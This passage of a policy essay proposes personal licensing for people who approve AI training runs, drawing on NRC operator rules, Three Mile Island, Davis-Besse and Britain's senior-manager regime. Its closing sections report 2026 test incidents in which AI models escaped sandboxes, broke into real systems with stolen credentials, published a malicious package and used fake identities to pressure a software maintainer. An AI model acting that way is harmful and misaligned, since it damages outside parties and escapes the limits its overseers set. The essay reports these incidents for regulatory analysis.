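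Self-certification has an advantage because an employer sees people work every day, while an examiner sees them for a few hours. Reactor owners also have a strong interest in competent operators, because a bad accident would destroy the plant. An AI developer's interest is weaker. If its model helped somebody attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and the model would keep earning money until someone withdrew it. The regulator should therefore trust developers' certificates less than the NRC trusts plants' certificates, at least until courts or legislators make developers bear more of the cost.

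State examiners can also come under pressure. Regulators can come to see matters as the industry does, a problem political scientists call capture. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 73 of 126 letters about early drafts of Part 53 came from license holders and industry groups, 31 from members of the public and 21 from non-governmental organizations. This is weak evidence of capture, since the people who must follow a rule naturally write about it most, but it gives some idea of whom the staff hear from.

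Governments can push in the same direction. The executive order behind Part 57 and the September proposal directs the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. The case for the general license rests on the design of the plants rather than on that order, but a state examination is still only as strict as the current government wants. If legislators wanted an examination for AI to last, they would have to write the basic requirement into the statute, as Congress did for reactor operators in section 107, and leave only the details to the agency.

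### Is a training run self-reliant?

Pretraining on a well-sealed cluster comes closest to meeting Part 53's conditions. The run can pause safely if nobody is available, and a badly designed run does outsiders no harm as long as the parameters stay on the cluster and the model cannot act on the world.

A single wrong network setting could violate the condition about human error, so a developer would have to build protection that a mistaken approval could not undo. For example, it might use a cluster with no physical connection to the internet and limit the only link out to a speed at which copying the parameters would take months. Staff who launched runs there could reasonably work under a general license. The regulator would approve the facility and the training program and receive a list of staff names, more often than once a year because AI staff change jobs quickly.

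When a developer connects a model to tools, uses it inside the company or releases it, safety depends on people reading test results correctly, noticing odd behavior and being willing to say no. Release is the clearest case, since the developer cannot recall published parameters.

Under Part 53, a reactor counts as interaction-dependent until the company shows otherwise with numerical safety limits and a risk assessment. AI developers have no accepted equivalent of either, so under the same default nearly everything they do today would require individual licenses. This default is a reasonable place to start because it would reward the first company to build a cluster that it could show to be safe against its own staff. Companies would object that nobody knows how to give the required proof, which would be a fair complaint if the rule were permanent.

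Every developer would still need some individually licensed people, since it has to use or release its models to earn money from them. A sealed cluster would also change far more often than a reactor does. Each new connection could end the cluster's self-reliant status, and someone with an individual license would have to be available to take over.

State examinations would be a poor measure of whether someone will refuse a release that her chief executive wants, though this is where this logic most calls for them. For such decisions, a regulator should probably borrow from Canada and Britain. It could certify the person itself, as Canada does, and base that decision partly on her record of approvals and refusals. It could also have the power, as Britain's regulator does, to tell a company at any time that someone is no longer fit for the role.

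## Personal accountability: penalties, authority and protection

Every AI developer already has something to lose if a launch goes badly. A personal license would put one named employee at risk too, and might give that employee a stronger basis for refusing to launch. Nuclear regulation does both, through different rules. Part 55 sets out most of the penalties for operators, while the rule that protects people who raise safety concerns also covers the many plant workers who have no license.

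### What an operator can lose

Under 10 CFR 55.61, the NRC can revoke, suspend or modify a license for a material false statement, for drug or alcohol violations, or for any fact that would have justified refusing the license. It can also act when an operator violates the Atomic Energy Act, her license or an NRC rule, or when it decides that her conduct is a hazard to safe operation. That last ground is broad because the conduct need not break a specific rule. The NRC also does not always have to prove intent, because the section covers a failure to observe the rules as well as a willful violation.

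The agency can also ask a court for an injunction or for payment of a civil penalty. Willful violations of many Part 55 rules are crimes, and so is attempting or conspiring to violate them. Part 55 exempts some sections from criminal liability, mostly definitions and application procedures, but not the requirement to hold a license, the ban on compromising examinations, or the conditions of the license. Someone who knowingly worked the controls without a license, or an operator who knowingly took a shift while drunk, could therefore face prosecution.

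In practice the NRC is much gentler. The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions* (2025) lists ten people up to mid-September and includes no fines or bans. Each person received a notice of violation, a formal public finding that they broke a rule. Nine of the notices were at Severity Level III and one at Level IV, on a scale where Level I is the most serious. At least six of the ten were current or former reactor operators, out of about 3,950 license holders. One of them, at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, had done licensed work while under the influence of alcohol.

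The NRC can bar people from the industry for a fixed period or permanently, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). In 2014 the agency asked for comments on shorter bans and wider use of fines for deliberate misconduct, because a ban of a year or more can seriously damage someone's livelihood and a notice of violation does far less, ExchangeMonitor (2014) reported. Under the January 2020 edition of its Enforcement Policy, the agency still would not normally fine an individual. The main exceptions are for people who mishandle protected security information and for some company officials who fail to report safety defects.

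An AI regulator would have the same problem in a different form. Revocation would frighten an authorizer less than it would a reactor operator, because an engineer who lost her authorizer's license could probably find well-paid research work that needs no license, while an operator trained for a single plant might have to leave the control room for good. But a three-month suspension could keep the engineer out of her company's next launch, which colleagues would notice, and a regulator could impose it without having to decide that her career should end.

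### How the NRC divides the blame

The NRC holds companies responsible for what their employees and contractors do, so in most cases it cites the company. It typically acts against an individual only if the violation had actual or potential significance for safety or security. If the person has no license, the misconduct normally must also have been deliberate. Licensed operators are more exposed to enforcement because the NRC's rules apply to them directly, but the NRC rarely acts against them for violations that were not willful.

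When it does act, the NRC looks mainly at how serious the violation was and at the person's actual position in the organization, whatever her job title. It may also consider whether she or the company gained from the violation, how much of the fault lies with management, and whether she admits the violation. If a person with a lot of responsibility commits a very significant violation, the agency starts from a five-year ban, which it can shorten or, in significant cases, make permanent. It typically takes no action against an employee if bad training or inadequate procedures led to her mistake. An AI regulator should copy that provision almost word for word, because companies write their own procedures for training runs and many of those procedures are new.

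The NRC can hold both an operator and the company that runs the plant responsible for the same conduct. An operator at Arkansas Nuclear One visited websites unrelated to his work hundreds of times while on watch in the control room. On March 13, 2025, the agency issued him a Level III notice of violation for deliberate misconduct. It issued another to Entergy, the plant's operating company, the same day for failing to follow its own written procedures, so neither could defend itself by blaming the other.

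Section 50.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Deliberate misconduct*, extends personal responsibility beyond license holders to employees of the plant and of its contractors, suppliers and consultants. They may not knowingly cause the company to break a rule, or deliberately give the NRC or the company information they know is materially inaccurate or incomplete. Four of the ten notices in 2025 cited this section. A fifth cited the equivalent section for users of radioactive materials, after a hospital's radiation safety officer reported inaccurate survey results following a spill.

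An AI law would need a similar rule even if it licensed only a few people. A tester who hid a failed evaluation would do as much damage as an authorizer who ignored one. The rule would also cover a cloud provider's engineer who helped a customer disguise one large run as several small ones. It would punish only what people do knowingly, so junior staff would have little to fear from honest mistakes.

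The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions* explains that staff weigh a violation's actual and potential consequences, any interference with the agency's oversight, and willfulness. A violation can rank at the highest severity level even if only luck prevented harm. The Commission's revised policy, which took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026), also grades operators' violations more finely, so a minor breach of a medical condition on a license no longer has to count as serious. An AI regulator would need to judge near misses too. If an authorizer skipped a required test and the model turned out to be harmless, the regulator could learn little about her judgment from that outcome.

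Fines on companies are also small. In 2024 the NRC took 73 escalated enforcement actions, its term for the more serious ones, and proposed fines in 14 of them, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. The proposed fines totaled $188,000, or about $13,400 each. A utility cares much more about the NRC's power to keep a plant shut, which the agency used against Philadelphia Electric in 1987.

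### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. For months, operators had been sleeping or inattentive on shift, especially overnight. Shift supervisors, who held senior licenses, had tolerated this or should have known about it. There had been no accident, and the reactors would have been running normally while the operators slept.

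The plant stayed shut for about two years. In 1988 the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and, unusually, fining 33 current and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The company's chairman and its president also left that year, after INPO sharply criticized its management.

The operators' fines were small even then, and the NRC's later reluctance to fine individuals suggests that it did not see these fines as a model. Losing two years of electricity sales cost the company far more than either set of fines. The licenses did give the agency a list of everyone who was supposed to be awake, with a legal duty attached to each name, so it could examine each person's conduct separately. But licensing had not prevented the sleeping. Colleagues on the same shift were best placed to report it, but did not do so for months.

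An AI authorizer could neglect the job less visibly than a sleeping reactor operator, by approving every request without reading it. A regulator could look for this in the scheduler's records. If someone approved forty changes in a row within a minute of receiving each one, an inspector would have good reason to ask what she had looked at.

### False statements at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through roughly six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressure.

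The NRC had asked plants of this type about nozzle cracking the previous summer, and wanted those most at risk to inspect by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, persuaded the agency to let the plant keep running into February 2002. The company's written answers were misleading about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years, when boric acid deposits had hidden part of it.

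FirstEnergy paid an NRC fine of $5.45 million and, in 2006, another $28 million in an agreement that spared it from prosecution. A grand jury indicted engineering manager David Geisen, systems engineer Andrew Siemaszko, and a consultant who had helped draft the answers. Juries acquitted the consultant and convicted Geisen and Siemaszko, who each received probation and a fine of under $10,000. None of the three was a control-room operator, and the operators had done nothing wrong by running a plant their engineers had told them was sound.

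The NRC also barred Geisen from the industry for five years, but one of its licensing boards later set the ban aside because the agency's staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false. The jury at his criminal trial could convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. The NRC's deliberate misconduct rule requires actual knowledge, so in this respect the ban was harder to justify than the conviction. A legislature drafting an AI version would have to choose between the two standards, and deliberate ignorance seems the better one for executives, who can easily arrange not to see a worrying test result.

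Siemaszko said he had pressed for a full cleaning of the lid and that the company had made him a scapegoat. He was convicted, but prosecutors charged no senior executive. A false statement is much easier to prove against the people who wrote it than against those who wanted the plant to keep running.

### Authority in an emergency

A senior operator's license also lets her approve emergency departures from the plant's license, which the plant's managers cannot do without someone of her rank. In an emergency, Section 50.54(x) lets a plant depart from its license conditions or technical specifications, the detailed operating limits attached to the license. The action must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect the public, with no obvious way to provide equivalent protection within the rules. Section 50.54(y) requires approval from a licensed senior operator at minimum, and the NRC's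 *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest rank that may give it. The plant must then tell the NRC, normally within an hour.

When the commissioners approved the proposal to let operators depart from the rules in an emergency, in the early 1980s, Commissioner Roberts asked the agency to consider the circumstances carefully before taking enforcement action over such a departure, according to an NRC record of the vote. Without that caution, an operator might follow a rule she knew to be wrong for the situation, because nobody could punish her for following it. Part 53 of the NRC's regulations keeps this power and extends it to generally licensed operators, so the agency evidently regards emergency authority as part of the job, whether or not the operator has passed a federal test.

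For slower problems, a plant can ask the NRC not to enforce a limit, for example when obeying it would force a shutdown with no safety benefit. The departure still counts as a violation, and the agency normally takes action over whatever caused the problem.

An authorizer's emergency power should mainly be a power to stop or restrict AI training and use. Shutting down a reactor can itself create risks, and an operator may have to break a rule to keep water flowing to the core. Stopping a training run or cutting off an AI agent's network access rarely creates such risks, so an authorizer should not need special authority to do either, even if the company has promised customers continuous service. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on could hurt patients, so the authorizer might limit its functions first.

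Authority to loosen restrictions in an emergency would be dangerous. An executive might argue during a cyberattack that only the company's newest model could stop it, and that the authorizer should therefore connect the model to the internet before testing was complete. The argument could be right, but someone could make it in almost any crisis, usually with a commercial reason to want the model in use. Such a decision should need the regulator's consent as well as the authorizer's.

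### Protection for people who raise concerns

Section 50.7 forbids a plant or its contractors from firing or otherwise punishing an employee for protected activities. These include reporting a possible violation to the NRC or to the employer, testifying, and refusing to do something unlawful after telling the employer why it is unlawful. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate her with back pay. The NRC can separately penalize the company. Employment and settlement agreements may not stop workers from taking safety information to the NRC.

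The protection does not cover an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer, and a worker who has reported a concern can still lose her job for a legitimate reason. The NRC relied on these provisions to answer an industry comment that people might use discrimination claims to hide their own misconduct.

The NRC found it harder to deal with people who report a problem they helped cause, because punishing them discourages others from coming forward, while sparing them weakens deterrence. The agency sees only one or two such cases a decade, but one dragged on because staff could not decide what to do. Staff proposed that the NRC typically punish such a person only if she was a company official, her actions also justified serious enforcement against the company, and she still worked in the industry or might return to it. Having acted on a more senior official's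 order would count in her favor.

These cases would probably be more common at AI developers, because the people who know that a company skipped a test or misreported a result will often be the ones who ran the test. A rule that treated them like the executive who gave the order would keep them quiet.

### Britain's named executives

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. A parliamentary commission had found after the financial crisis that senior bankers escaped blame because responsibility for their decisions was collective or unclear. Unlike Part 55, which starts with the person at the controls, the British rules start with senior managers.

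A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting the job. The firm must give the regulator a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities, and together these statements must cover every important area. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the manager responsible for the area where it happened, but only if it shows that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect. Below the senior managers, the firm itself certifies each year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

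The best example for AI is a failed computer project at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system built by SABIS, which had the same Spanish parent company. The system failed, many customers could not use their accounts, and service did not fully return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It would have fined him £116,600 if he had not settled.

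Abarca accepted SABIS's assurance that it was ready without adequately checking the basis for it, including whether SABIS's subcontractors were ready. The regulator did not have to show that he wanted the launch to fail or had lied about it. An AI authorizer could easily make a similar mistake by accepting a safety team's one-page summary, or a cloud provider's statement that a cluster was sealed, as proof that a model was safe to train.

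TSB's fine was about 600 times Abarca's, and the regulators announced no penalty against the chief executive, who had left in September 2018. The regime was meant to hold the most senior executives accountable, but the only individual penalized in this case was the executive closest to the technology. The regulators have used the regime against a chief executive at least once, in 2018, when they fined Jes Staley, then head of Barclays, £642,430 for how he responded to an anonymous letter whose author he had tried to identify.

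The Prudential Regulation Authority published an evaluation of its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in December 2020. About 95 percent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behavior. This is weak evidence, because the firms were telling their regulator about its flagship policy, and few had probably measured behavior before the regime began in 2016. Comparing failures before and after the change would give better evidence, but serious failures are rare and many other rules were introduced around the same time. In July 2025 the government and the regulators proposed loosening the regime, partly by removing the certification requirement from statute.

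### Could a license holder refuse a launch?

An authorizer's refusal would stop a run only if the scheduling software blocked any run she had not approved. An executive with an administrator's password could still bypass the block, so the regulator should treat any bypass as a deliberate violation by the person who did it.

Executives could also respond to a refusal by looking for another authorizer. Suppose a company has four, and each would refuse a doubtful launch 70 percent of the time. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figure could be higher or lower, but having more license holders makes a single refusal less likely to stop a launch. The company could fix this by attaching each refusal to the run. Anyone who later approved the run would have to read the reasons and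 answer them in writing, and the regulator would receive both the refusal and the reply.

Part 55 is a less useful model here than its reputation suggests, because an operator's license ends when her employer fires her, even if it fires her for being difficult. Only section 50.7 protects her from this. An authorizer would need that kind of protection from her first day, and it should cover refusals that turn out to be mistaken. If it covered only correct refusals, she would approve any training run she could not prove dangerous, which for new models would be almost all of them.

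### The scapegoat objection

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company that built it. Her examples include the accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where investigators and the press focused mostly on people who had been struggling with confusing machines.

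The objection applies strongly to AI. Hundreds of people shape a model, software launches most of the jobs, and executives decide how much time to allow for testing. An authorizer signs at the end. If the model later does serious harm, the signature will be the easiest thing for a journalist or prosecutor to find, and the company will readily point to it. The Davis-Besse case suggests that this can happen even under a regulator that considers a person's rank and management's share of the fault.

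People become scapegoats when they have blame without control, and a well-designed license can give them control. A licensee who can stop a run, see the raw test results and take the time she needs has far more control than a pilot with four minutes to understand a failing aircraft. Her liability should be limited to what she knew and the checks she should have made, and the company should answer for the harm the model does. An executive who overrules her should have to sign for the run himself, under the same penalties.

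This reply works only if somebody records the pressure as well as the decision. A license would put the authorizer's name on many more documents, but it would not by itself record the name of the vice president who called to pressure her the night before. The regulator could require executives to put any request to speed up or reconsider a decision in writing, in the same file as the approval. Some would still telephone, but an authorizer who noted the call at the time would have evidence, which Siemaszko largely lacked, and an executive who knew she might note it would be more careful.

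Britain's statements of responsibility would also help, because a company would have to name the executive who sets the schedule and testing budget as well as the engineer who approves the run. If an accident followed a rushed test, investigators would already know who was responsible for the rush.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company's investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

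The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

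The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a real policy that the company would have overlooked in someone it found less troublesome. The researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could be true whichever account is right. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

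A personal license might not have helped these researchers. Their published accounts describe research and contact with outside groups and do not mention approving training runs or releases, so a law that protected only authorizers would probably have left them out. Section 50.7 is a better model because it covers employees generally. An authorizer depends on researchers like these to tell her what a model can do, and she will make worse decisions if they are afraid to speak.

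Section 50.7 protects reports to the employer and to the government, so copying it exactly would leave reports to METR unprotected. An AI version would have to name outside evaluators as protected recipients, at least those that the company or the regulator had appointed. Whether to protect work like Balesni's is a harder question because it involved contact with competitors. A company has good reasons to control what its rivals learn, so the regulator could set up a channel for sharing safety information between companies instead of protecting every private conversation.

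Secrecy rules would still be necessary, because details of how agents escaped from a test environment could help an attacker. The NRC fines people who deliberately release protected security information, though it considers why they did it and whether they tried to limit the damage. The problem at OpenAI is that the company wrote the policy, investigated the breach and chose the punishment. An AI law could require companies to list in advance what staff may tell an appointed evaluator, and treat those disclosures as permitted even if an internal policy later prohibited them.

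It would also need a way to decide between two accounts like these. In nuclear cases, a worker who complains to the Department of Labor must show that protected activity contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the worker anyway. Under that test, OpenAI would have had to produce the policy, the messages that broke it, and evidence of how it treated other employees who had done the same. If the violations were as clear as it says, it could have met the test without much trouble. California's SB 53 gives some AI staff whistleblower protection, but the three researchers' dispute was over contact with an evaluator, and a law meant to cover evaluators needs to mention them explicitly.

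## Does licensing operators prevent accidents?

Every operator in the control room at Three Mile Island held a federal license when about half the reactor's core melted on March 28, 1979. Licensing does not guarantee safety, but it may make accidents rarer. This effect is hard to measure because no American commercial power reactor has run with unlicensed operators for comparison.

### Three Mile Island

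The accident began at about 4 a.m., when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel kept giving off heat after the chain reaction ended and still needed cooling. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

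Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system. The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The stuck valve was at the top of that tank, so the level rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill, because a full pressurizer can no longer control the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, they shut one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Water kept escaping for more than two hours, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift had a backup valve closed.

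President Carter appointed a commission, led by John Kemeny, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. The report attributed much of the crew's mistake to poor training, unclear procedures and a confusing control room.

The commission's findings about examinations are a problem for anyone who wants to copy the license. The plant's training program met the NRC's standards, and its candidates had scored above the national average on the NRC's tests. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on their average score. The operators had also practiced on a simulator, owned by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, that could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. The license certified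 that they had learned the material they were taught, part of which was wrong for this accident.

The control room made the accident harder to diagnose. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the crew had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The gauges that would have pointed to the leak were on the back of a panel. Nobody noticed for eight minutes that two valves on the backup water supply to the steam generators were closed, probably left that way by mistake after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have shown that they were closed. The commission thought this delay made little difference to the outcome.

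In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake could be very serious at another plant. He urged them to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

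### What changed, and what deserves the credit

The NRC raised the pass mark on its written examination from 70 to 80 percent in 1980 and added a minimum score for each part. It also required an adviser with technical training on every shift. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that a crew could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the accident. They also reviewed the layout of their control rooms and installed displays that grouped the most important readings.

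In section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress directed the NRC to set training requirements for operators, supervisors and technicians, including simulator training and operating tests on simulators. The NRC's 1987 revision of Part 55 introduced the plant-referenced simulator. For most other staff, the agency preferred to rely on the industry's accreditation program. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding rules. The rules the NRC issued in 1993 cover nine groups of workers, including mechanics, electricians and chemistry technicians, most of whom need no license.

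American reactors became much more reliable after 1980, with automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor that year to fewer than one a year by the 2000s, according to industry figures. Licensing itself cannot explain the change, because operators already held licenses before it. Better examinations and simulators may explain some of it. But in the same years utilities founded INPO, the NRC put more inspectors at plants, and engineers fixed recurring equipment faults, and nobody has found a convincing way to separate these effects.

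Ownership seems to have mattered too. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares reactors that regulated utilities sold or spun off with reactors they kept. Hausman found no sign that safety got worse after the change of ownership, and some measures improved. Operators in both groups held the same kind of license. The study covers events much milder than a meltdown, because there have been too few serious accidents to compare.

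The U.S. Navy runs its reactors outside Part 55, with its own training, examinations and inspections, and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. This suggests that a civilian license is not the only way to get competent operators, though the comparison is rough because the Navy also selects its crews carefully, holds them to military discipline and keeps many of its records secret. Both the Navy and the post-1979 NRC require demanding, repeated testing by people outside the crew.

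### Where the errors happen

The most useful count of human errors is *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (NUREG/CR-6753), which Gertman, Hallbert and colleagues at a national laboratory in Idaho produced for the NRC in 2001. They started with 48 events at commercial plants that earlier NRC work had flagged as significant for safety. They dropped 11 in which human performance played no part, and read the plants' reports and the NRC's inspection reports on the other 37. For 23 of these, they also used computer models of the plants to calculate how much each event had raised the risk of core damage.

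The study found 270 human errors, an average of about seven per event, and every event involved more than one. Latent errors, which people make before an event and nobody discovers until it happens, outnumbered active errors, which people make while responding to it, by four to one. The latent errors included mistakes in design, maintenance and operations, and failures to correct problems that plant staff already knew about. At Three Mile Island, the closed valves would count as a latent error and the decision to cut back the emergency cooling as an active one.

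The study cannot show that operators matter little, though it is often taken to mean that. It covers only events in which people had already made mistakes, so it leaves out every case in which a good crew caught a fault before it became an event. The ratio also counts all errors equally, although one active error melted the core at Three Mile Island. License holders may also have made some of the latent errors, since some happened during operations.

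A later event at Davis-Besse shows how hard it is to score a crew's performance. In June 1985 the plant lost all water supply to its steam generators. An operator made things worse by pressing the wrong buttons, and the crew then restored the supply by hand within minutes. A count of errors would include that mistake but not the recovery, which is what the training was for.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) gives newer figures that support the same conclusion. It attributes about 80 percent of events to human error, but only about 30 percent of those, or 24 percent of all events, to the worker who touched the equipment. It attributes the rest of the human errors to weaknesses in the organization. These are round numbers in a training manual, so they are much weaker evidence than the NRC study, and mostly show that the industry has accepted that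 study's conclusion.

If AI incidents follow the same pattern, licensing the person who approves a training run would directly address only a minority of the errors. It could address more if the license required her to look for mistakes other people had already made.

### Licensing in other occupations

Economists have studied licensing in many jobs, usually by comparing places or periods with different rules. Most find that it raises prices or pay, and few find that it raises quality. In the studies covered by a 2015 White House review, *Occupational Licensing*, stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of 12 and with higher prices in nine of 11.

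*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examined states that let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision. The price of a routine child checkup fell by 3 to 16 percent, and infant mortality and malpractice premiums did not change. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) studied a rule that in effect required American accountants to complete a fifth year of college. The number of first-time exam takers fell by about 15 percent, and those who qualified did not have noticeably better careers.

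The clearest evidence in favor comes from childbirth. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses differences in when American states and cities began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. Requiring a license cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Many midwives of the period had little formal training, so the license set a minimum where there had been none, whereas adding a fifth year to an accountant's education raises an existing minimum.

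Like the midwives, AI authorizers have no outside minimum standard to meet. In both jobs, the harm at stake is rare, severe and hard for the people exposed to it to judge beforehand. The usual drawbacks of licensing, fewer workers and higher prices, would hardly matter for a job that a few dozen people hold. The effect is small, though. If licensing reduced serious AI incidents by the same proportion as deaths in childbirth, 14 incidents would become 13.

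### An open connection that nobody noticed

The 2026 testing incidents allow a more direct check, because the published accounts describe which settings were wrong. Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it could help criminals break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find data hidden on a simulated network. A company called Irregular builds and runs such exercises for several leading developers.

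Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into the systems of real organizations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in a test Irregular ran in May, according to software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026).

The test machines had internet access when they were supposed to have none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and says that neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic looked for it in July. In its instructions, Anthropic told its models that they were offline. Irregular's engineers had also invented a company as the target of one exercise, and its name matched a real domain. They usually check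 for this, but the site was little known, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the miss to human error.

In four runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

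Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,006 test runs, and its September assessment added a fourth that the first search had missed. The fourth case dated from January, so connections that should have been closed had been open at least some of the time for about six months.

A licensed authorizer would probably have caught the open connection if her license had required her to test it. She could have logged in to a test machine and tried to load a public web page, which takes a few minutes. Anthropic writes that carefully checking every internet path beforehand would have helped. A signature without a test would have achieved nothing, because everyone involved believed the machines were sealed. The people running these exercises trusted a specification, much as the operators at Three Mile Island trusted a light that showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's position.

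The matching name was harder to catch because someone could register a new domain after a careful check. Irregular now thinks it should repeat the check before each run. On a sealed network, though, the name would have been harmless.

Time pressure may have played a part. Irregular says that a typical round of testing takes 48 to 72 hours and involves thousands of simulations. That is enough time for a connection test but not for reading the logs, because the models broke out in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks that are supposed to be there. An authorizer who supervised ten trial runs would have had at most about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing the problem, so to catch it she would have had to find the fault in the settings.

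The accounts leave out most of what a regulator would want to know about the people involved. Neither company gives the name or job of the person who approved the tests. Neither explains what the misunderstanding was, who last changed the network setting, or whether anyone on either side was responsible for checking it. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison that the tests were "intended to be isolated", but did not say who was meant to make sure they were. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular's post is unsigned and gives few details of the fixes.

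It is also unclear whose authorizer should have tested the connection. Irregular controlled the machines, while the developers supplied models with their usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Four developers used the same contractor, but if each of them relied on Irregular's word, only Irregular's own check could have caught the problem. A rule would have to make one person responsible for the connection test, and the developer's authorizer is the better choice because she can refuse to hand over the model.

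### Internet access that someone chose

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different problem. It had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this access was standard in the institute's cyber testing at the time but no longer is.

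According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models on a challenge between two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real people or organizations. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, which the institute ran 43 times. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The behavior began on July 25. The institute's security team noticed it on July 28 because of unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and shut down every run within an hour.

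When models were weaker, someone judged that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and the institute admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough. Someone also wrote task instructions that in some runs led the model to conclude incorrectly that the challenge had no solution within its intended limits. The institute does not state in its summary who made the first judgment, when they made it, or who had the authority to reverse it.

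A licensed authorizer would probably have caught the bad instructions if she had to confirm that each task could be solved as written. She would have been less likely to question the internet access, which was normal at the institute and common elsewhere. In preparing for an examination based on accepted practice, she would have learned to approve it, much as the operators at Three Mile Island learned to fear a full pressurizer. Still, she would have had some warning, because the institute already used finer network controls in all its tests except the cyber tests.

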